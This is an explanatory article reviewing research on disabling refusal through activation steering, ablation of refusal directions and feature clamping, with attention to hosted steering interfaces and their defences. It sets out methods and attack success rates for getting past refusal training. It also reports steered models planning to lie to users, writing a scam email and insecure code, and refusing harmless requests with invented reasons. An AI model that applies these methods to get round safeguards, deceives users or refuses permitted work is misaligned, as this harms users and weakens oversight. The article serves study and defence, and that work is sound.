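# Disabling Refusal in Hosted Closed Models Through Steering and Activation-Editing Interfaces

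## What a steering interface lets a user change

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Some developers publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Others keep the weights private and sell access to a hosted closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude. Customers send text to a provider's servers and get text back, but never receive the weights.

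As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Activation steering changes some of these numbers to alter the model's output. Anyone who has the model's weights can do this. A few providers have also built steering interfaces, which let users change a hosted model's activations while it runs without giving them the weights. Researchers want these interfaces for studying how models work, and software developers want them for adjusting tone or style. The safety problem is that model developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a control that can change a model's tone may also change its refusals. Most of what researchers know about this comes from open-weight models, because they can access those models' activations directly.

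### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through dozens of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on one token position at a time. Each of these parts adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

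*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats the residual stream as a channel that all layers share, so a direction measured at a single layer can be described as running through the whole model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that because components add their outputs to the stream, what one component writes can influence any later component, even one many layers on. Later layers have no separate record of where a contribution came from, so they treat a vector added from outside the same way as one written by the model's own layers.

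### Refusal training, and what it leaves in place

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and in the process it learns about chemistry, programming and many other subjects. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using example conversations and ratings of its answers. This refusal training changes how the model responds to such requests but does not remove the knowledge it learned earlier.

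There is fairly direct evidence that a model keeps its knowledge when refusal is disabled. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports tests of open-weight chat models on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Removing a single direction linked to refusal from the activations made the models refuse less and produce unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. The edit supplied no facts, so whatever the unsafe answers contained must already have been in the weights. An unsafe answer can still be wrong or useless, so the result concerns willingness more than competence. A developer who wants the knowledge itself gone has to keep it out of the training data or try to train it away, which leaves less for a user who disables refusal to recover.

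Two rates measure a model's refusal behavior. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

A heavily edited model may stop refusing but produce gibberish, which would count as a successful attack if only refusals were measured. The 2024 experiments therefore scored refusal and safety separately, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) evaluates accuracy alongside refusal and over-refusal.

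### Where steering vectors come from

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that a user or researcher adds to the residual stream to shift behaviour. The usual recipe needs only two sets of examples. One set shows the behaviour, the other lacks it, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two:

v = (average h on examples with the behaviour) − (average h on examples without it)

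A steering vector can be computed by averaging the residual-stream vectors at a chosen place in the model for two sets of examples, then subtracting the negative set's average from the positive set's. *Steering*, documentation from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, illustrates this with slang. The negative examples are stiff business sentences, the positive ones are the same sentences in slang, and the direction between them makes a model write more casually. The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets have in common, such as topic and grammar, but not accidental differences. If the slang sentences also happen to be shorter, the vector will partly represent shortness. Applied to harmful and harmless requests, the same subtraction gives the refusal direction.

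Vectors made this way are unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which a vector that worked on some inputs had a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies that found results highly sensitive to steering strength, with one fixed strength often working poorly across varied inputs. Users of a steering interface will probably need some trial and error, which is practical if the provider allows many requests.

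### Addition, ablation and clamping

Addition is the simplest edit. The user picks a vector v and a strength m, and the service computes

h′ = h + m·v

at the chosen place. A positive m pushes the model toward the behaviour and a negative m pushes it away.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along one direction. Let r be that direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the edit subtracts exactly that much:

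h′ = h − (h·r) r

A two-dimensional example shows how adding a direction differs from ablating it. Suppose r = (1, 0) is the refusal direction, so the first coordinate tracks how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, and some request produces h = (5, 2). Adding r with strength −3 gives (2, 2), a weaker inclination to refuse, while strength +3 gives (8, 2), a stronger one. Ablation gives (5, 2) − 5·(1, 0) = (0, 2), which removes the refusal component and leaves the other coordinate unchanged.

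Addition with strength −5 would also have given (0, 2). For another request, with h = (1, 4), the same addition gives (−4, 4), well past zero, while ablation gives (0, 4). The results differ because addition shifts every input by the same amount, while ablation removes only the component that is present. Such overshoot is one plausible reason why strength matters so much, because later layers then receive values that rarely or never occurred in training.

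Feature clamping needs an extra piece of machinery. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one on the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and offered it behind a chat page. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, gives the construction. In the notation used here, it has two steps:

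f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list f of feature values, and ReLU sets any negative value to zero. The decoder turns f back into ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the feature values, which drives most of them to zero on any given token. Each feature that remains active contributes its value times its own direction, a column of W_dec, to ĥ.

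The reconstruction is never perfect, and an interface that simply swapped ĥ for h would damage the model. Goodfire kept the leftover ε = h − ĥ and put it back unchanged. If a user fixes feature j at the value c, and d is that feature's direction, everything else cancels and the edit comes down to

h′ = h + (c − f_j) d

So clamping is addition along the feature's direction, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. (A constant push is the simpler variant. Anthropic describes its own feature steering as adding a constant in the feature's direction.)

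In the toy example, suppose the autoencoder represents h = (5, 2) as one feature with direction (1, 0) and value 4, leaving an error of (1, 2). Clamping the feature to zero gives (1, 2), whereas ablation gave (0, 2). The remaining 1 in the first coordinate is part of the error term, which the user cannot change because clamping only affects what the autoencoder has captured.

Goodfire found that turning up a single feature usually worked, but preventing a behaviour often required setting several features to negative values, partly because the autoencoder had learned near-duplicates that respond to similar inputs. Some features had little or no effect, even though others that looked very similar steered the model reliably.

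Feature labels can also be misleading. Goodfire had Claude write each label from examples of text that activated the feature, but found that this works poorly for many of the most influential features, which often respond to punctuation or formatting tokens. A label may then describe the punctuation mark rather than what the feature does. This makes it harder for users to find the feature they want, and is a bigger problem for a provider that uses the labels to decide which features are dangerous.

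### Why the weights stay untouched

All three edits change values that the server computes anew for each request and discards afterward. The model's weights stay the same.

Ablation has an exact equivalent that changes the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes both methods. One subtracts the component along r from the stream at run time. The other subtracts it in advance from every weight matrix W that writes to the stream, replacing W with W − r rᵀW. Both have the same effect on the output, because once no component can write along r, there is nothing to remove at run time. But the security implications differ. Someone who holds the weights can make the change once, keep the altered model and pass it on. A user of a hosted service has the altered behaviour only while the provider's server applies the edit, and the provider can log or refuse each edit.

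The edit can also apply to just one user. Servers process many people's requests together, but each request has its own rows of numbers, and software can add a vector to some rows and skip the rest. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that brings this to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The operator sets a default method, strength, location and vector, and any request can override them. Without the plug-in, vLLM gives no access to these internal states. The paper reports that steering with the plug-in adds only a small delay to text generation. If that holds up in ordinary use, providers have little engineering reason to withhold steering.

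The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets users change much more. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code. The software converts the code into a graph of operations, which the server inserts into the model's computation for one run. Many researchers share one loaded copy of the model, and none of them permanently alters it for the others.

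### What the user may send

Providers differ most in how much freedom they give the user. The most restrictive let users choose only from a preset list of features. Anthropic's beta, for instance, offered "a subset of Claude's internal features". Ember, Goodfire's later service for the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gave users more help in choosing. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, users could describe the behaviour they wanted and let the service pick the features, search the features by meaning, or submit two sets of text and get back the features that distinguish them. Each request then included the resulting edit as a short block of settings.

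Besides choosing a feature, a user can set its strength. Goodfire's 2024 chat page limited each feature to a range between the highest value seen in its labelling data and the negative of that value. Strength matters to refusal because a feature with no noticeable effect at a low setting may have a large effect at a high one.

Users have the most freedom when an interface accepts an arbitrary vector. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features of open models, accepts one from any signed-in user as a list of numbers. Neuronpedia's *Steering* also documents a choice of methods. The default adds the vector to the activations. Another multiplies the part of the activations that lies along the vector by the chosen strength and leaves the rest unchanged. At strength zero, this is the ablation formula. A third method stops the activations from going past a set value along the vector, and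 Neuronpedia uses it to hold a model to its assistant persona. The same sort of control can therefore protect or undo trained behaviour, depending on who sets it.

Aleph Alpha's steering concepts fall between a menu and an arbitrary vector. The user sends pairs of example sentences, and the service computes a direction from them. Because the choice of examples largely determines the direction, the risk seems closer to that of an arbitrary vector. The server's operator can also load ready-made concepts from text files, and offering only those would limit users to a menu.

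An older Aleph Alpha control changes attention instead of adding a direction. Attention scores set how much a model draws on each earlier token. In *AtMan*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) multiply the scores of chosen tokens by a factor in every layer. Aleph Alpha's *Complete* shows the control on the company's Luminous models, where a factor below 1 suppresses a stretch of the prompt and a factor above 1 amplifies it. Given a prompt about buying a game and a party hat, the model's continuation is about wearing the hat or playing the game, depending on the weight given to the word "game". Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* documents the same control in a later product. The control can only amplify or suppress what the prompt already contains, so it gives users much less precise control over refusal than a free choice of vector would.

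### Three places to put a restriction

A provider that wants to offer steering and keep refusal intact can intervene before the edit, on the edit, or after it.

A provider can limit what users steer by keeping a blocklist of forbidden features, as Goodfire did with some of its harmful features. A blocklist depends on the provider knowing which features matter, and it does nothing against a user who may upload any vector.

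For free vectors, the corresponding measure is a projection filter, which applies the ablation formula to the user's vector v instead of to the model and adds only v − (v·r) r. In the toy example, a submitted vector of (3, 4) would reach the model as (0, 4). The filter protects refusal only if r captures all of it.

A backstop classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. It doesn't restrict the user's edits to the main model's activations and operates regardless of what they are, so it works with any of the interfaces described above. Once the main model no longer refuses, however, the classifier has to catch every harmful exchange by itself.

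### Which models outsiders have been able to steer

| Interface | What the user could send | Model | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's beta (2024) | Changes to a subset of features | Claude | No |
| Goodfire's Ember | Features and strengths | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes |
| Neuronpedia | Features, strengths, uploaded vectors | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.3 70B and others | Yes |
| NDIF | Code acting on the model's internals | Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B and others | Yes |
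| Aleph Alpha's steering concepts | Pairs of example sentences | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by default | Yes |
| Aleph Alpha's attention controls | A factor for part of the prompt | Luminous | No |

Some of these interfaces have closed. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its autoencoder demo and API, though Neuronpedia's *fall update* lists Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B among those that visitors can steer on Neuronpedia. NDIF offers only open models, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to models like GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation, and argue that companies could adopt NDIF's design while keeping their weights secret.

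The services in the table that accept arbitrary vectors or code run models whose weights anyone can download, so the interface gives a user who wants to disable refusal little that a copy of the weights would not. Only Anthropic's beta let outsiders steer a closed model along its internal directions, and it offered a limited set of them.

None of the papers and service documents named above reports anyone disabling refusal in a closed model through a steering interface. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because the outsiders best placed to run the experiment were the users of Anthropic's beta, who had to agree when they applied not to use steering to cause harm or to "bypass Claude's ethical training".

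## Refusal as a direction in activation space

A steering interface can disable refusal only if refusal corresponds to something a user can steer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the 2024 study behind the JailbreakBench results above, found that shifting activations along a single direction changed refusal in all 13 of the open-weight chat models it tested. In principle, another network could spread the decision too widely for this to work.

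The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The developers of Qwen and Yi had relied on fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, while the developers of Gemma and Llama had used preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers. The researchers found each model's refusal direction by averaging over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and needed no examples of harmful answers.

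### Two tests of cause

A difference between averages shows only a correlation. To find out whether the refusal direction affects behaviour, the researchers had to change it and observe the result.

The first test, ablating the direction, made the models answer many requests they had refused. Reliable refusal in these models therefore depends on the direction, but the test does not show whether it also depends on other things.

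In the second test, adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Adding the direction can therefore cause a refusal when nothing in the request calls for one. The yoga answer was a fluent refusal with a made-up reason, whereas a push along almost any direction that is large enough to disrupt a model normally produces nonsense.

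The researchers concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and both tests support this. The tests do not show that it is the only direction with these properties, and later work has mostly been about whether others exist.

A smaller experiment suggests that ordinary text attacks act on the same direction. Certain strings of apparently meaningless text, added to the end of a harmful request, make a model answer it. The experiment tested only one such string on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The string cut activity along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high.

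### Results by model family

The study also reports attack success rates for six of the models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The researchers removed the direction by editing the weights, which has the same effect as ablating it at run time.

| Model | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
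| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone doesn't explain the gap. The two families may differ in how strongly they follow system instructions.

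The effect of the system prompt matters more for a hosted model than for a downloaded one. As the researchers point out, someone with the weights can delete the system prompt, whereas a provider can keep it in place. Doing so would have cut the attack success rate from 62.9% to 4.4% for Llama-2 70B, but would not have reduced it for Qwen.

The edit did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems) changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. Of all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score on these three tests outside the original model's 99% confidence interval. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. The researchers note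 that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse, so some drop is unsurprising.

Ablation also disturbed the models' ordinary text prediction less than adding a vector did. A hosted service that offers only addition would therefore give its users a somewhat less precise method.

The researchers called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

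### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that control refusal. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. To find these directions, they used the models' gradients, which measure how small changes in a vector affect the output, instead of averaging activations.

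Even when it looked for only one direction, this search found directions that were about as effective as the difference in means under ablation and, on average, more effective under subtraction. They also reduced the drop in TruthfulQA performance by 40% on average. The difference in means is convenient, but evidently not the best available estimate of a refusal direction.

The researchers then found whole regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other. The cone consists of every non-zero combination

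λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ ≥ 0

With two directions, b₁ and b₂, the combinations with non-negative coefficients fill the quarter of the plane between them, and any vector in that quarter should control refusal. The coefficients can't be negative because part of the vector would then point away from refusal.

In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the team found cones of up to five dimensions. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time on JailbreakBench. As the number of dimensions grew, ablating the weakest directions had less effect. The effect was already fading at five dimensions, so five is not an exact count of refusal mechanisms. The decline was slower in larger Qwen 2.5 models, which the team tested up to 14 billion weights. Larger models have longer activation vectors (5,120 numbers in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B),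 which may leave room for more directions.

Two perpendicular directions can still act on the same mechanism. The team ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one and found that activity along the averaged direction also fell in later layers. Ablating the averaged direction likewise reduced activity along the perpendicular one. Later layers transform the activations non-linearly, so directions that are separate in one layer can affect each other further on.

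The researchers therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other equally prominent in the activations at every layer. Several directions came close to this standard and still disabled refusal much more often than random directions did, though each additional one worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the averaged direction. Combining several averaged directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. These results are good evidence that refusal depends on more than one mechanism, at least in this two-billion-parameter model.

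The count could be too low or too high. The search used the same target answers for every direction, which may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues also could not rule out that they had missed some regions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, for example when a request lacks necessary information, exceeds the model's abilities or treats the model as a person. Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

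The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The refusal directions for hate speech and assistance with crimes were nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.92. The directions for incomplete requests and general safety refusals were much less similar, at 0.13.

To test the directions, the researchers assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused exactly half of each. Steering toward refusal increased refusals of both, whereas a useful edit would increase refusals of harmful prompts and reduce refusals of harmless ones. At the strongest setting on Gemma, all eleven directions raised the refusal rate to at least 98% on harmful prompts and at least 88% on harmless ones. Llama's results varied more but followed the same pattern.

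The directions mainly changed the style of the refusal. Steering along the direction for humanising requests made a model stress that it was not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the harm-related directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. The paper describes the directions as a "shared one-dimensional control knob".

That description fits steering toward refusal better than removing refusal, which is what an attacker wants to do. Gemma normally refused 50% of harmful prompts. It refused none after ablation of the direction for crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, but still refused 34% to 45% after ablation of any of four directions unrelated to safety. Llama still refused 35% to 64% of harmful prompts whichever direction the researchers ablated. Ablating the humanising direction improved Llama, which then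 refused 64% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones.

Hawasly and Boughorbel suspect that Llama has redundant paths to refusal that survive the loss of one direction. But their directions for Llama may simply have been poor, because they used a fixed extraction point for each model. The 2024 study searched for the most effective direction and succeeded on Llama-3 8B, a closely related model.

A sparse autoencoder for Gemma, with 16,384 features at each layer examined, helps explain why such different directions have such similar effects. For each of the eleven categories, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that best separated prompts calling for refusal from ordinary prompts. Between 421 and 591 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. Each direction seems to be a different mixture of these shared features and some specific to its category.

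### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

The 2024 researchers did not establish what their direction represents. It might be refusal itself or something earlier in the process, such as danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Researchers compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with activations a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered despite its refusal training. Their activations resembled those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled those of accepted harmless requests just before the answer, so the model had represented the harm and still answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

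Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model call them harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

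A user who suppresses only the refusal direction would therefore get answers from a model whose activations still mark the request as harmful, which a provider could detect. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a simple activation probe that uses this signal, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier. Of the requests that had got past the models through persuasive wording, Latent Guard caught 42% to 75% and Llama Guard at most 18%. On Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 54% of requests inside adversarial prompt templates, while Llama Guard caught 91%. Fine-tuning a model on up to 400 harmful examples made it accept harmful requests but barely changed the signal.

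None of this work tested the probe against a user who can steer the model. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the model's own judgment of whether a request is harmful, so a user who can upload vectors could probably defeat the probe too. The provider could prevent this by also running the request without the user's edits and applying the probe to that run, which would take some extra computation.

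### One direction or many

These findings conflict only if "a single direction" means the only one. Two directions can each be necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 5, where a and b are its activations along two directions, and a harmful request gives a = 4 and b = 3. Erasing a leaves a total of 3 and erasing b leaves 4, so either edit turns refusal off. For a harmless request with both at zero, adding 6 to either one turns refusal on. A researcher who tested only a would correctly report that removing it stops refusal and adding it causes refusal, but would not learn that the same is true of b.

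By the same arithmetic, a model would still refuse a request with a = 6 and b = 6 after losing either component, but not after losing both. This would account for the gains that Wollschläger and colleagues got from combining directions. No one has shown that real models work by adding up two numbers, but the example shows that the results are compatible.

A provider that restricts directions has to cover every direction that disables refusal, because a user needs only one. Some of the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are at right angles to the averaged refusal direction, so filtering that direction out of a user's vector would leave them unchanged. Screening users' example sentences for harmful content could also miss a working direction. One of the eleven directions comes from harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ablating it left Gemma refusing only 4% of harmful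 prompts.

For a closed model, the imbalance is smaller than it looks, because the user must first find the direction. Researchers found the perpendicular directions with full access to the weights and gradients of small open models. A user of a hosted model usually has neither and must work from the activations, features or example-based vectors the interface provides. How hard the search would be under those conditions is an open question in this literature.

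### Larger models and mixtures of experts

These experiments tested models with up to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones showed little sign of being more resistant. Removing the direction worked about as well on Qwen 72B as on Qwen 7B, and the larger Qwen 2.5 models had more working directions. Extending either trend to today's closed models would be guesswork, since their developers also train them differently.

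Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each layer contains a set of feed-forward networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A refusal direction might be harder to exploit in these models because each token can take a different path through the network.

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) tested the open models GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. Subtracting the refusal direction from the residual stream gave attack success rates of 65% to 95% on JailbreakBench, not counting incoherent answers as successes. That range includes runs with safety instructions in the system prompt, so the protection seen with such instructions in Llama-2 does not seem to be general.

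The team also computed vectors from the output of individual experts. The vector from the best single expert achieved 78% of the full effect on average, but only 54% when it had to be applied at the same location as the full edit. Safety instructions weakened these narrower edits considerably. Much of the refusal signal is therefore available from one expert, but some lies elsewhere in the layer.

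Earlier attacks had switched on or off the experts that became more active on harmful requests, with success rates mostly between 20% and 40%. Marbut and colleagues found that an expert's activity poorly predicted whether its vector would affect refusal. A provider therefore could not rely on routing statistics to decide which experts to protect.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model generates a chain of thought before its final answer. A refusal can arise at any point in that chain, so an edit could fail in more than one place.

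*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* covers four open models: two small DeepSeek-R1 distillations (models trained on the outputs of a larger one), Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers generated several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then several answers from each chain. Fixing the chain made the answers much more consistent in whether they refused. In the distilled Llama model, the chain's opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. For one harmful request, two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

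Ablating a refusal direction made all four models more compliant with harmful requests, though less reliably than in chat models without reasoning. Their scores on harmless reasoning tests also typically fell by 5% to 30% of the original level, a larger drop than the roughly one point that chat models had lost on standard tests.

GPT-OSS-20B is the most relevant of the four to closed models. OpenAI trained it with methods similar to those it used for o3, a closed reasoning model. The training explicitly taught GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought, but ablation still raised its compliance. It is also one of the mixture-of-experts models on which subtracting a refusal direction succeeded at least 65% of the time.

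Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the activations from that of the written reasoning. They used one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 100 harmful instructions that it always refused.

| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
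| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

Under steering, the model still refused most requests when its original reasoning was kept, but answered nearly all of them when it could write new reasoning. Pasting that new reasoning into a run without steering still led the model to answer 48% of the requests.

The paper's conclusion that reasoning makes a model more robust to activation edits is too optimistic for a steering interface. A service that applies the user's edit throughout generation would also apply it while the model writes its chain of thought, which is the 94% condition. The 39% result would correspond to a service that switches steering on only for the final answer. This restriction might be easy for a provider to add, but the experiment did not test it as a defence, and 39% is still a high failure rate.

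Yang and colleagues suggest that a provider might detect a refusal signal in the activations and then suppress the chain of thought. This may carry some risk, because in their experiments removing the original reasoning raised compliance under steering from 39% to 70%. The compliance rates come from an automatic safety classifier that matched human labels 86% of the time. They could not repeat the experiment on proprietary models, whose developers do not release the unaltered reasoning.

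## Anthropic's feature steering on Claude

All the refusal experiments described above used open-weight models. The clearest evidence for a closed commercial model comes from Anthropic, which steered features inside Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and offered selected outsiders a limited version of the same control.

### Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model, released in March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied the version that customers were using, which had already gone through refusal training. They trained three sparse autoencoders on its residual stream, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% that could not be steered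 through the features. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features.

To test what a feature did, the researchers clamped it at a multiple of its highest recorded value. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features changed behaviour that Anthropic had trained for safety reasons. Clamping a feature for insecure code at five times its maximum made the model write a program with a memory bug that the unsteered version avoided. Clamping a feature for secrecy at the same multiple made the model plan to lie to the user.

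The test most relevant to refusal used a feature active on text about scam emails. The researchers requested an email asking someone to send money. The unmodified model refused, calling the request unethical and potentially illegal. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum, the model wrote an email asking the recipient for $1,000,000 to deal with an unspecified emergency.

The evidence is one published transcript of a mild request, with no attack success rate. People ask for money for honest reasons, so the original answer was arguably a false refusal. Anthropic's own staff made the edit, with full access to the model. Still, the transcript shows that changing a single feature can override a refusal in a closed commercial model, and the researchers list circumventing safeguards among the things steering can do.

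The feature responsible was about scams rather than refusal. Turning it up presumably pushed the model so strongly toward writing a scam that it no longer refused, although the paper does not trace the mechanism.

The researchers also looked for features that contribute to refusals, using attribution to estimate how much each feature pushes the model toward one next word over another. On a request for instructions to make an illegal drug, the largest contributor to the word "cannot" was a general feature for harmful content, active on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The paper reports no experiment that turned this feature down. If the attribution is right, this feature helps to produce refusals, whereas turning up another harm-related feature helped to produce a scam, so a provider could not tell from the labels alone whether a harm-related feature would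 promote refusals or harmful output.

Some edits only partly overrode Claude's trained behaviour. When the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. A much smaller change disturbed the model's persona. With a feature linked to AI assistants clamped at minus two times its maximum, Claude answered a question about its identity by calling itself a person. Refusal is part of the assistant persona's behaviour, so this feature might also affect refusal, but the paper does not test that.

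### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours that same week, anyone could try one of these edits on Anthropic's website. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes this version of the model, which had the bridge feature turned up. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

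Users could type any prompt, but Anthropic chose the feature and set its strength. The company said the edit differed from both a system prompt and fine-tuning. It also said the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception.

### The Beta Steering API

Anthropic invited outside developers to apply for what it called the Beta Steering API (an API lets a customer's software use a service directly), which would let them choose which features to steer from a subset of Claude's internal features. It also offered testers documentation and example code and, if there was enough demand, a Slack channel for talking with Anthropic's team and one another. Anthropic said it could not admit everyone, and asked applicants who they were and how they would use steering so that it could set priorities.

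Applicants accepted Anthropic's commercial terms and agreed not to use steering in production systems or customer-facing apps, to cause harm, or to bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor all their use of the API and revoke access at any time, for any reason. Participation was unpaid and not confidential, and Anthropic asked testers to share what they built and comment on the design.

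These conditions protect refusal by screening and monitoring users. They would deter an identifiable developer who could lose their account, but a rule against bypassing Claude's training does not make bypassing it harder. The technical restrictions are unknown. The form does not name the Claude model, list the features, give the range of strengths, or specify whether a tester could steer several features at once.

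It is unclear what became of the beta. A short news item in The Decoder, *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*, repeats the offer but does not describe anyone using it. The application form is undated, and Anthropic's October 2024 evaluation of feature steering does not mention the programme. None of the three sources states how many applicants Anthropic admitted, what they built or when access ended.

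### How far Claude could be pushed

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how steering 29 features affected Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the features concerned subjects such as age, gender, discrimination and politics, because the researchers were interested in reducing social bias. They used two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and PubMedQA, to check whether the model still worked. They also used BBQ, which measures nine kinds of social bias through multiple-choice questions, and another set of questions about abortion and immigration.

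The researchers tried steering factors between −20 and 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Outside that range it fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example in which the model had to complete a sentence about a nurse. With a feature for awareness of gender bias at factor 5, the model completed the sentence and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. At factor 12, it abandoned the sentence and rambled about elementary-school teachers.

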